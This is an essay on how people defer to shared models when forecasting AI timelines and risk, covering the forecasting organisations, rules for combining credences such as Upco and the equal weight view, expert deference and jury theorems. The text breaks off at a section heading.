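# Deferring to shared models when forecasting contested technical risks

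## The forecasts, the forecasters and why most people cannot check them

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly address two questions. One is when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the work of a software engineer, or changing the world about as much as the industrial revolution did (the usual meaning of "transformative AI"). The other is how hard it will be to make such AI safe. The answers affect which research a foundation should fund and whether a student should start a five-year degree, yet very few people making such choices have worked out the answers themselves. The rest borrow them, usually from one of a few shared models, which are published forecasts, calculations or scenarios that a whole community uses as the starting point for its own estimates. Believing a shared model's result because its makers seem reliable, without following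 their reasons, is a form of deference.

People in the field call an answer to the "when" question a timeline. They usually express difficulty as the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, informally called "p(doom)". The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for a version of p(doom), the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and at 10% if progress up to 2030 is rapid.

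Numbers like these only roughly indicate how hard the engineering is, because they also depend on guesses about what people will do. Some of the institute's respondents expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything that large could happen. Two people could agree on the engineering difficulty and still give very different figures because one trusts governments more.

### What a forecast contains

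A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the dates when a milestone might arrive and the possibility that it never will. Forecasters usually quote only the median, the date by which they see a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived, or sometimes the mode, the most likely year. More careful forecasters add an 80% credible interval, with a 10% chance that the milestone arrives before the interval and a 10% chance that it arrives after.

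Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and the lead author of the scenario AI 2027, has a reputation for expecting powerful AI very soon. *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), examines his published forecast for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The median was 2030 and the mode was 2028, though Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by 2028. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential term, which gives 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Someone who hears "2030" and plans for arrival in the next presidential term is planning for an outcome that Kokotajlo thought would probably not happen.

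Summaries can easily omit a forecast's conditions as well as its spread. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming that it does happen, the median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. For a person who gave exactly those answers, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the date at which it reaches 50% is between 2050 and 2065. Summarising the result as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out the 20% chance that it does not happen before 2100.

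The milestones differ too. Kokotajlo and his colleagues now forecast an "Automated Coder", which they define as the point when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project also makes explicit that its dates assume development as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it.

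| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brendan Halstead | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035, if nothing slows development | AI Futures Project |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 | Ord |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away | Ord |
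| Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 | Ord |
| Median surveyed expert | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens | Forecasting Research Institute |

Some of the spread in the right-hand columns is real disagreement, and some arises because the forecasts are about different events. A company could stop employing human programmers years before AI transforms anything else.

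### Who makes and circulates the forecasts

A few organisations appear repeatedly. LessWrong is a web forum for the "rationalist" community, and many researchers in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI act according to human values) publish there first. The Effective Altruism Forum has a similar role for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of giving and working that do the most good. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded about 25 years ago, started much of the thinking about alignment and is still the best-known source of pessimism about it.

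Much of the money comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Most of the older literature uses that name. The funder grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) says that it has supported AI safety since 2015 and that the couple had given over $4 billion across all causes by the time it changed its name. 80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good with their careers and heavily emphasizes work on AI risk.

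METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what leading AI models can do, and its best-known chart tracks the length of the tasks they can complete. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after he broke with OpenAI in 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The project wrote AI 2027 and regularly updates its authors' timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute runs tournaments and a regular expert survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The field is small. When a reporter visited METR for The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, the group had about 30 people in a shared building in Berkeley, California, one floor below the AI Futures Project.

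### Why the field left the universities

Most shared models appeared as web pages, forum posts or reports, and few went through a journal. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* explains the field's reasons for working this way. Until recently, most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Federal funding agencies had little interest in funding it. Training a leading model came to require more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no computer science department has. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and somebody who expects human-level AI within two years doesn't want to spend those months on formatting and peer review.

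So the field built its own system for training, funding and publishing. Training programmes such as MATS pair newcomers with mentors. Donors close to effective altruism pay for these programmes and for many of the jobs afterwards. Researchers post their results on LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum.

Publishing outside journals has brought real gains. Research comes out while the models it studies are still current, nonprofit researchers choose their own questions, and even a critical article in Transformer credits the forums with detailed, quick and good-faith discussion that traditional venues rarely manage. Forum readers also catch errors. After the Forecasting Research Institute posted *Introducing LEAP* on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers objected to how it had reported a question that asked panellists to predict other people's judgement. The blogger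 titotal published a full breakdown of the mistake, and the institute revised both the post and the report, a process that would probably have taken a journal more than a year.

What the field lost was mostly outsiders. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of AI models, rediscover methods that academics already had. Funding and attention bunch around a few ideas. Funders, researchers and company staff are often friends or housemates, and Transformer worries that in such a setting groupthink can pass for truth. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, as the article discloses, so the criticism comes from inside the circle too.)

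The missing peer review probably matters less for forecasts than for experiments. A referee can check a forecast's arithmetic but can't test whether AI will transform the world in 2035. It matters more that the forecasts lacked readers who don't share the starting assumptions and would have asked why anyone should accept them.

### Why checking is so hard

Feedback on long-term forecasts comes late, if at all. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 experts and superforecasters for a tournament on long-term risks to humanity. Three years later, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 near-term questions and found the two groups about equally accurate, which doesn't help a reader decide which group to believe about 2100.

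Short-range questions sometimes resolve very quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled human 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The institute reported that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts had clearly underestimated the pace on that measure. Yet even a run of such results need not change anyone's timeline. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for multi-decade timelines, differ largely over how much benchmark scores mean. They could agree on every score for years and still disagree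 widely about the date. Safety forecasts are even harder to learn from, since a prediction of human extinction can come true only once and nobody would be left to use the result.

Forecasters also disagree about the reference class, the set of past cases from which to take a base rate. An engineer estimating the cost of a bridge can look at thousands of other bridges, but it is less clear which past cases resemble AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale of technologies devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, they gave a 35% chance to the level of electricity, 24% to the level of agriculture and 11% to the level of the rise of humans. Someone who reasons from electricity will expect decades of gradual adoption, while someone who reasons from the rise of humans has only one case to go on.

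Extrapolating from AI's own past has a related problem, which Gregory Lewis (2026) describes in *General capability* as the lack of a good y-axis. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but no measure of AI capability has such constant units. Test scores may therefore accelerate while the underlying ability grows steadily, or the other way round.

Studies that could test the forecasts are also expensive, and few doubters can afford them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that one part of such a study, timing two skilled people on each of 50 new tasks that take 32 hours apiece, would need over 3,200 hours of specialist labour and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

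Open models don't remove the problem. The AI Futures Project lets anyone change the inputs to its model on a website, which is more than most forecasters offer. The simplest version, in the project's August update, needs three inputs: how much AI speeds up programmers today, how long the gain (the speed-up minus one) takes to double, and how large the speed-up must be for the Automated Coder milestone. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 times, 5 months and 20 times. With those values, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

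But a METR study had found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April survey of Anthropic's staff, the average speed-up was 4 times. The formula gives a wait of 33 months for a speed-up of 1.2 and 13 months for a speed-up of 4. Kokotajlo himself chose the 5-month doubling time partly by deferring to two other researchers. To improve on these estimates, a reader would need to study programmers at work inside companies that rarely admit outsiders.

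Some of the evidence is not public. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. Everyone else has to rely on METR's interpretation of the evidence, and METR admits to significant uncertainty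 about that interpretation.

As of December 2026, AI has proved major theorems and writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but forecasters still disagree about when it will take over AI research entirely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read METR's findings as a sign that AI able to improve itself without human help might be less than a year away. That same month Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's work to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in practice than the well-known charts imply, and that the gap is growing. METR's caveats are consistent with his argument, since its estimate rests on tasks that are easy to verify and, as Infobae notes, may overstate the real improvement. On safety, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's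 July models was low, though its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could examine those models, but nobody can yet examine the far more capable systems that the argument about difficulty concerns.

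## Deference, persuasion and independent impressions

Most people who accept METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before do so because it came from METR. They haven't seen the redacted evidence, and they would presumably drop the finding if METR withdrew it. This is deference, which means changing a belief because of what someone else believes and how reliable they seem, rather than because of their reasons.

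Being persuaded by an argument is different from deferring to the person who made it. Someone who works through Ramez Naam's argument that AI handles shorter tasks in practice than the charts imply, and finds it sound, has a reason to keep believing it even if Naam changes his mind without saying why. *Epistemic deference*, a short note on the subject, adds that people can defer only if they don't know the "full story", meaning the reasoning behind their own position and other people's. An expert's opinion is useful mostly as a sign that good reasons exist, so it is less useful to someone who already knows them.

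Taking facts from a source is different again. A reader might accept METR's measurement that a model completes tasks of about three hours, then work out a timeline independently. That reader relies on METR for a number but doesn't defer to anyone about the timeline. The distinction isn't sharp, because METR chose the tasks and decided what counts as success, but a forecast for 2040 involves far more judgement than a test result does.

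People also say "defer" when they mean "obey". An employee may plan a project around AGI in 2030 because the head of the organisation has told everyone to, while privately expecting it in 2045. Such orders let a large group work to one plan without anyone having to change their beliefs. They become a problem when employees start to believe the planning assumption, which happens easily because the boss often does know more. Organisations that are reluctant to give orders can make this worse by pressing staff to share the belief when an explicit instruction would have been enough.

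How much the forecaster and the student can tell each other also matters when deferring. A student who questions a forecaster for an hour can explain their own situation and find out which parts of the forecast are shaky. Most readers of a shared model have only an article, and if they guess what its author would advise, they are deferring to an imagined person.

### One disagreement, three answers

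People who say they are deferring may be doing different things. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) asked people to name the sources of their timelines. One reader replied that "deference" had at least three meanings: adopting another person's probability, moving some of the way towards it, and treating it as evidence.

Suppose a student puts the chance that AI can do all of a software engineer's work by 2030 at 20%, and an expert puts it at 60%. The student could adopt the expert's 60%, or average the two equally and get 40%. A simple way to treat the expert's figure as evidence is to multiply the odds. The student's odds are 1 to 4 and the expert's are 3 to 2, so the product is 3 to 8, or about 27%.

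The last method is the Upco rule (short for "updating on the credences of others", a credence being a degree of belief). Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, write it as follows for two people with probabilities p and q:

new probability = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.6, this is 0.12 / 0.44.

The confident expert moves the student by only 7 points because Upco treats 50% as the figure of someone who knows nothing either way, so 60% counts as weak evidence in favour. Easwaran and colleagues call this the break-even point, and they let the user change it by dividing the multiplied odds by the new break-even odds. If the student thinks the expert would also have said 20% before studying the question, the break-even odds are 1 to 4 and the answer becomes 60%, the same as adopting the expert's figure. If the student thinks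 the expert is an enthusiast who would have said 60% whatever the evidence, the answer stays at 20%. A break-even point of 36% happens to give 40%, the same as averaging.

The choice between the three answers depends largely on what probability the expert would have given before seeing any evidence. It is hard to see why that should be 50% for a dramatic technology arriving by a particular date, so plain Upco probably gives the expert too little weight in this example.

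Adoption is right when the expert knows everything the student knows and more, and reasons well. Easwaran and colleagues describe two people who share all their information and agree on a figure. If one of them then collects more evidence and the other doesn't, the second should adopt the first's new figure. Plain Upco is right when two equally reliable people have entirely separate evidence and 50% is a sensible starting point.

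Averaging is harder to defend in general. It can never leave anyone more confident than the more confident of the two people was at the start, even when it should. If two doctors separately reach 97% and 96% confidence that a dose is correct, each has in effect checked the other's work, so both should become more confident. Upco gives 99.9%. The result of averaging also depends on the order in which opinions come in. Someone at 30% who averages first with a person at 50% and then with one at 80% ends at 60%, but would end at 52.5% if they met them in the opposite order.

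Averaging does better when people have the same evidence and differ over how to read it. Two people who each say that a fair die has a one in six chance of landing on six shouldn't change their minds on hearing each other, yet plain Upco would move them both to one in 26. Easwaran and colleagues describe a less extreme case, in which two weather forecasters study the same data. The data support either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. Each forecaster reads them as supporting 60% but is only 75% sure of having read them correctly, so each says 55%. Their agreement makes it 90% likely that 60% is the correct reading, which gives a 58% chance of rain. Plain Upco would give 60% and averaging 55%. People who follow AI have usually read many of the same reports, so they are often closer to the two forecasters than to the two doctors.

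Elga (2007) defends a related idea, the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement*. He argues that if a friend is as good a judge as you are, you should give the friend's conclusion as much weight as your own. He imagines two equally good judges of a horse race who disagree about which horse won. If one of them could reasonably stay 70% confident of being right, the disagreement alone would give that person evidence of being the better judge, which is absurd. Equal weight doesn't require averaging, because Upco, like averaging, gives the same answer whichever person holds which figure.

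The difference between moving towards an opinion and treating it as evidence is clearest when both people are confident, because the two approaches can then shift the student's forecast in opposite directions. If the student is at 95% and the expert is at 80%, adoption and averaging both lower the student's figure. Under plain Upco, the expert's 80% is still evidence in favour, so the student rises to almost 99%.

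Timelines add a further problem because they spread probability over many dates. Toby Ord divided Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. The student might assign 10%, 15%, 20% and 55% to the same periods. Upco would then multiply each pair of figures and rescale the results to add up to 100%, leaving the student at 12%, 22%, 11% and 55%.

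If we divide "everything later" into two periods, and both people split their probability equally between them, the student's total for "everything later" drops to 38%, though neither person's opinion has changed. With four periods, someone who knew nothing would give each one 25%, so Kokotajlo's 24% for the late period is almost no evidence. With five periods, the same person would give the two late ones 40% together, so his 24% looks like evidence for an early date. Easwaran and colleagues acknowledge that their rule depends on how the possibilities are divided, and the remedy is to set the break-even figures by hand. Anyone who merges timelines with a formula has to make this choice, even if they don't realize it.

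*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) makes a stronger case for Upco when the opinions are about objective chances. Multiplying those opinions in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own, even though one never hears what that evidence was. The paper also shows that laypeople can sometimes use the rule when experts disagree.

### What it means to treat someone as an expert

Philosophers state complete deference as a rule about conditional probability:

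P(A, given that the expert's probability for A is x) = x

Elga, who adapts the term "expert" from Haim Gaifman's 1988 work, gives the example of a weather forecaster. If she gives a 60% chance of rain, so does he. He defers to her information, assuming that she has all of his and more, and to her judgement, assuming that she draws the right conclusions from that information. Either assumption could be wrong. He might know something she doesn't, or she might be drunk and misjudge good information.

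Ned Hall distinguishes two kinds of expert in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004). A database expert deserves deference for having more information, and an analyst expert for being better at working out what information implies. An engineer at an AI company who has seen unreleased models is a database expert about AI progress but may be a poor forecaster. A superforecaster may be an excellent analyst with no access to those models.

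When the adviser has good judgement but lacks some of one's information, the right figure is the one she would give if she had it. Suppose Elga has secretly been seeding the clouds. The forecaster's 5% for rain is then far too low, and he should ask what she would say on learning about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom one treats in this way a "guru". In symbols, if X is the extra information and P′ is the adviser's set of probabilities:

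P(A, given that the adviser has P′) = P′(A, given X)

The company engineer should use a public forecast like this, by asking what the forecaster would conclude after a week with the unreleased model.

A subtler difficulty is that real experts may not be sure they deserve deference. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such experts modest. Suppose "the expert" means whoever is the best-informed forecaster, and that this is Ann, who is only 70% sure of it. Under the basic rule, the student supposes that Ann's opinions are the expert's and then agrees with her about everything. But on that supposition the student is certain that Ann is the expert, while Ann is still only 70% sure, so the student can't match all her opinions and the rule contradicts itself.

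The usual repair is to adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning that she was the expert, but this rule is too weak. Dorst and colleagues describe an expert who assigns only a 20% probability to whichever of two possibilities is true. A person who is evenly split between the two can satisfy the repaired rule while knowing that the expert always leans the wrong way.

Their own proposal defines deferring to an expert as preferring, for any decision, that it be made with the expert's probabilities rather than one's own. They prove that this is equivalent to a rule about estimates, which they call Total Trust. If one learns that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least t, one's own estimate should then be at least t.

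This kind of deference doesn't always mean adopting the expert's probability. Suppose the student is at 50% on some claim, and knows that the expert will say 90% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. On hearing "90%", the student should go to 100%, because the expert would say that only if the claim were true. Even before hearing the expert's number, the student would be right to let the expert decide any bet on the claim, because the expert's probability will be closer to the truth than 50% either way.

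Dorst and colleagues also distinguish deferring to someone on every question from deferring only on some. A person can trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather without deferring to her on whether to throw out old bananas. Similarly, someone could defer to the AI Futures Project about when software engineering will be automated but not about how governments will react, even though a p(doom) estimate depends on both.

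### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

The expert principle covers only what a person should end up believing. Philosophers also disagree about what should happen to the person's own reasons. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief replaces them. On her view, a patient who has found a good doctor should set aside their own evidence, including anything they found in an evening of searching the web, rather than weigh it alongside the doctor's diagnosis. Zagzebski adapted the idea from Joseph Raz, who had used it to explain why people should follow legitimate political authority.

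The argument for replacing one's own judgment with an adviser's is based on track records. If an adviser is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, a listener who always agrees also scores 80. Suppose the listener instead overrules the adviser on ten questions that feel especially clear. If the adviser is right on eight of those ten, as usual, the listener turns eight right answers into wrong ones and two wrong answers into right ones, and finishes with 74. Overruling raises the listener's score only if the listener can pick out questions on which the adviser is wrong more than half the time.

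Jennifer Lackey, who criticises replacement in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) and elsewhere, thinks experts are better understood as advisers whose opinions people weigh along with everything else they know. If an authority's word replaced all the listener's own reasons, the listener would have no basis for rejecting an outrageous statement. In Elga's milder example, he would believe his forecaster about snow, but if she confidently predicted that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone mad. He thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, partly because nobody can be certain of having picked a good adviser.

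I think Lackey's side has the better of it for AI forecasts, whatever one says about doctors.

The track-record argument applies only when an adviser is known to have a better record, and nobody has such a record on questions about 2040 or 2100. Even on short-range questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate after three years of scoring. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* quotes the philosopher Patrick Hurley, who says that some subjects are so contested that practically no one can count as an authority on them. His examples are politics, morality and religion, but the date of transformative AI is a plausible addition.

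### Keeping two figures

People who weigh an expert's view along with their own need to know what their own view is. Effective altruists therefore distinguish an independent impression from an all-things-considered view. An independent impression is what a person would believe based on the arguments and evidence, setting aside what others believe. An all-things-considered view also gives weight to other people's beliefs. The student above might report an independent impression of 20% and an all-things-considered view of 40%.

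Clarke explains in the comments on his post that people can and should draw on others' arguments, as far as they find them convincing, when forming an independent impression. They give no weight to the mere fact that a clever person holds the view.

The all-things-considered view is better for making decisions, such as whether to start a long degree, because it uses more information. In a discussion, it is more useful to share the independent impression, because otherwise others can't tell whether they are hearing a new opinion or a repetition of an existing one.

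Keeping their own model also lets forecasters learn from new evidence. One of the replies to Clarke describes a person who replaces their own model with a cleverer person's estimate without understanding it. The new estimate may be more accurate at the time, but when METR next publishes a surprising result, this person won't know whether to raise or lower it and will have to ask again.

In practice the two figures become hard to separate over time, as the same commenter admits. Many people have no independent impression of AI timelines at all, and it is reasonable for them to say so. *tools for deferring gracefully* ranks original work as the most respectable option, open deference as "respectable enough", and deferring while pretending not to as the least respectable.

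### Mapping the steps taken on faith

Most people's beliefs are partly borrowed and partly their own. In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2020) suggests going through the argument for a belief and marking which steps one has checked. Years earlier, he had become convinced that AI safety mattered because superintelligence would be a big deal and nobody knew how to give it a good goal. He later saw that he had skipped several steps. AI might gain power gradually, some other technology might transform the world first, or useful safety work might be impossible until people knew how advanced AI would be built. He thinks all three objections have good answers, but he hadn't realized at the time that his argument needed them.

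Shlegeris draws a comparison with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician who wants to test the outline of a proof before filling in the details can type "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will assume that the step works and check the rest. Shlegeris wants people to know which steps in their own arguments they are taking on trust. Someone might write "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so" beside one step, referring to the philosopher who wrote an influential book on superintelligence. They can go on believing the conclusion, and they now know what sort of new information should change their mind.

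The AI Futures Project's three-input formula shows how this would work for a timeline. A programmer might have measured today's speed-up at work, taken the 5-month doubling time from Kokotajlo, and never thought about how large a speed-up should count as full automation of coding. Kokotajlo partly deferred to others on the doubling time, so the programmer would be indirectly relying on them too. The doubling time also matters a great deal, since raising it to 10 months would lengthen the wait Kokotajlo forecasts from 21 months to 42.

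Shlegeris prefers to base most beliefs on many separate arguments rather than one long chain of steps, so that he can lose one argument without immediately changing his mind about the conclusion. He also says that people in effective altruism generally have better opinions the longer they have been involved. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that this isn't true where the community is systematically wrong, because people who have absorbed the error won't notice it. Shlegeris answered that he had meant the claim to hold on average. Ngo's point still limits the method, since people can mark only the assumptions they can see, and those that everyone around them shares are the hardest to see.

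### Two hard cases

One of the model answers Clarke offers comes from someone who spent 30 minutes choosing their own numbers for the biological anchors framework, which estimates how much computing power transformative AI would need. They got a median of 2030, but hadn't studied the report behind the framework enough to know whether they accepted its assumptions. They relied on the framework's structure to turn their own numbers into a date.

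How much of a forecast is borrowed from a shared model depends on how far the user's inputs can change it. In the AI Futures Project's formula, raising today's speed-up from 1.2 times to 4 times only cut the wait from 33 months to 13. A user who thinks hard about the speed-up and leaves everything else alone will get a wait of less than about three years almost whatever they decide, because the result depends mostly on the assumption that the gain keeps doubling at a steady pace. That user has an independent impression of the speed-up but is still deferring to the model about the date.

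The other hard case is someone who hears technical reasons why AI is a certain number of years away and is convinced by them. A commenter on Clarke's post suspects that such people are often fooling themselves, using the reasons as an excuse to defer, and that what feels like technical evidence is nearly always "disguised testimonial evidence". Clarke replied that he had often done this himself.

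By the definition above, the person has deferred if the speaker's standing convinced them. They can check by asking whether the same reasons in an anonymous post would have moved them as far, and whether they could name a finding that would make the argument fail. If the answer to both is no, they have adopted the conclusion and some technical vocabulary without the reasoning.

"Nearly always" is probably too strong. Anyone can check that a gain has to double a little over four times to grow from 1 to 19, and once they have, it doesn't matter who told them. But most arguments about timelines also contain claims that a listener can't check in a conversation, such as how fast the gain is doubling inside AI companies. A listener who accepts those claims is deferring, even if they were persuaded of the arithmetic.

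The same commenter points out that the reasons a listener hears have already been filtered, because somebody chose which ones to mention and the listener chose whom to ask. A person could verify every argument they hear for short timelines and still have a lopsided view if the people they talk to don't know the counterarguments or don't bring them up. Even someone who has been persuaded by the arguments is therefore relying on other people to have shown them both sides.

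## The case for deferring, premise by premise

Some reliance on other people is unavoidable, but people can choose how much of it to accept. The argument for accepting a lot has five premises:

1. The answer to the question matters to what a person should do.
2. Working out a good answer alone would be costly.
3. Some other people or groups are more reliable on the question than the person is.
4. The person can tell who they are.
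5. People should act on the most accurate belief available to them.

If all five are true, the person should defer.

### A stronger version of the conclusion

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) begins with an easy case. Someone who thinks the bins go out on Thursday, but sees on Tuesday that all the neighbours have put theirs out, should suspect they have the wrong day. Lewis then makes the much more demanding claim that in virtually all cases, the opinions of a person's peers and superiors should dominate what that person believes. A peer is someone equally likely to be right about the question, and in his view people should give their own conviction no more weight than a single peer's.

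Lewis's main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of trees. After discussing a particular tree at length, Adam is 80% confident that it is an oak and Beatrice is 40% confident. Oliver knows nothing about trees but knows that the other two are equally reliable, so he has no reason to favour either and settles on 60%. Lewis thinks Adam should do the same. Adam's 80% already takes into account the leaves he has seen, so if he leans back towards 80% because of them, he counts them twice. Lewis concedes that averaging isn't quite the right formula, but his argument only requires a rule that treats the two judges alike, and the Upco rule also does that.

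For harder questions, Lewis suggests finding the people who study the subject, believing them if they agree, and having little confidence in any answer if they don't. Anyone who wants to overrule these experts has to explain why their own judgment would be better. Showing that economists forecast badly, for example, isn't enough, because the critic may forecast just as badly and know less economics.

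The forecasters disagree about AI timelines by decades, so a modest student following this advice would spread their probability over a wide range of dates rather than adopt AI 2027 or any other single shared model. Many people who defer would not expect that result. Lewis complains that effective altruists defer far too much to a few "thought leaders" within the movement and too little to experts outside it.

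### Why a crowd can beat its members

A group can be more reliable than a person even if none of its members is more reliable than that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the classic result, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, and each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others. As the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties), the majority becomes more likely to be right, with a probability that approaches 100%.

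With 11 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least six of them are:

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11 − k), for k from 6 to 11

This comes to about 75%. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, the same theorem implies that the majority is right even less often than each voter.

| Voters | Each right 60% of the time, independently | Each right 45% of the time, independently | Each right 60% of the time, with shared evidence that sometimes misleads |
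|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% | 65% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% | 80% |

The last column shows what can go wrong when voters rely on the same evidence. In this example, the evidence is helpful 80% of the time, when each voter has a 70% chance of being right, and misleading the rest of the time, when each has only a 20% chance. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, but no crowd can do better than 80%, because a larger crowd is even more likely to be wrong when the evidence misleads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between the theorem's two assumptions. Voters' errors are independent only when we hold fixed everything the voters have in common, and in some of those cases each voter is probably wrong.

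Similarly, when forecasters estimate a quantity, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of their number if their errors are independent and don't lean in one direction. If ten such forecasters are each typically 10 years out, their average is typically about 3.2 years out. AI forecasters mostly look at the same benchmarks and spending figures, so averaging ten of their forecasts reduces the error less than averaging ten independent ones would.

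### Whether the question matters, and what an answer costs

Before adopting someone else's forecast, it helps to check whether it would change a decision. A student who would start the same degree whether AGI arrives in 2035 or 2060 doesn't need a timeline to make that choice.

When the answer does matter, experts may know only part of it. A commenter on Lewis's essay cites British advice that men should drink no more than about 14 units of alcohol a week. The experts know more than drinkers about the risk, but the limit also depends on how much risk the pleasure is worth, and they have no special authority on that. Likewise, a student could defer to a forecaster about the chance of AGI by 2035 without deferring about how much they would regret skipping university.

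The premise that a good answer takes a lot of work to reach is true for almost everyone at first, but becomes less true as people learn. Joey (2022), in *Deference Culture in EA*, compares two donors. John has read one book about effective altruism, has a settled career and gives to the charities that GiveWell recommends. Joey thinks John has made the ideal choice. Sally has led a student group and works full-time at an effective altruist organisation. She knows of some opportunities that most effective altruists don't, and has spent several dozen hours investigating where to give. She gives to the movement's main funds anyway, because the people who run them have more experience. Joey thinks something is lost in her case, because she has already done most of the work of forming a view and then doesn't use it.

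In the comments on TsviBT (2025), *The problem of graceful deference*, TsviBT and the computer scientist Wei Dai disagreed about how far this applies to people who work on AI risk. TsviBT was working on decision theory in 2016, mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on it, and now wishes he had said so when people asked why. Dai objected that someone about to spend a career on AI risk could have become an expert on the strategic questions first. TsviBT answered that each of those questions would take at least a career, and that he had been a kid just starting out. Both have a point, but spotting a mistake in somebody's strategy takes much less expertise than designing a better one. Dai says he argued against several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgements at the time, in posts that others could have read.

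People can also overestimate how much work it takes not to defer. They can learn why forecasters disagree without building a forecast from scratch. In March 2026 a LessWrong writer described considering, half jokingly, assigning each face of a die to a different forecaster and adopting whichever timeline came up. Every forecaster on the list had thought about the question for longer than the writer had, so the writer saw no basis for choosing between them. The writer later decided that this had been a way to avoid thinking about AI, and that learning enough to understand the forecasters' disagreements wouldn't take long.

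### Whether the experts really are more reliable

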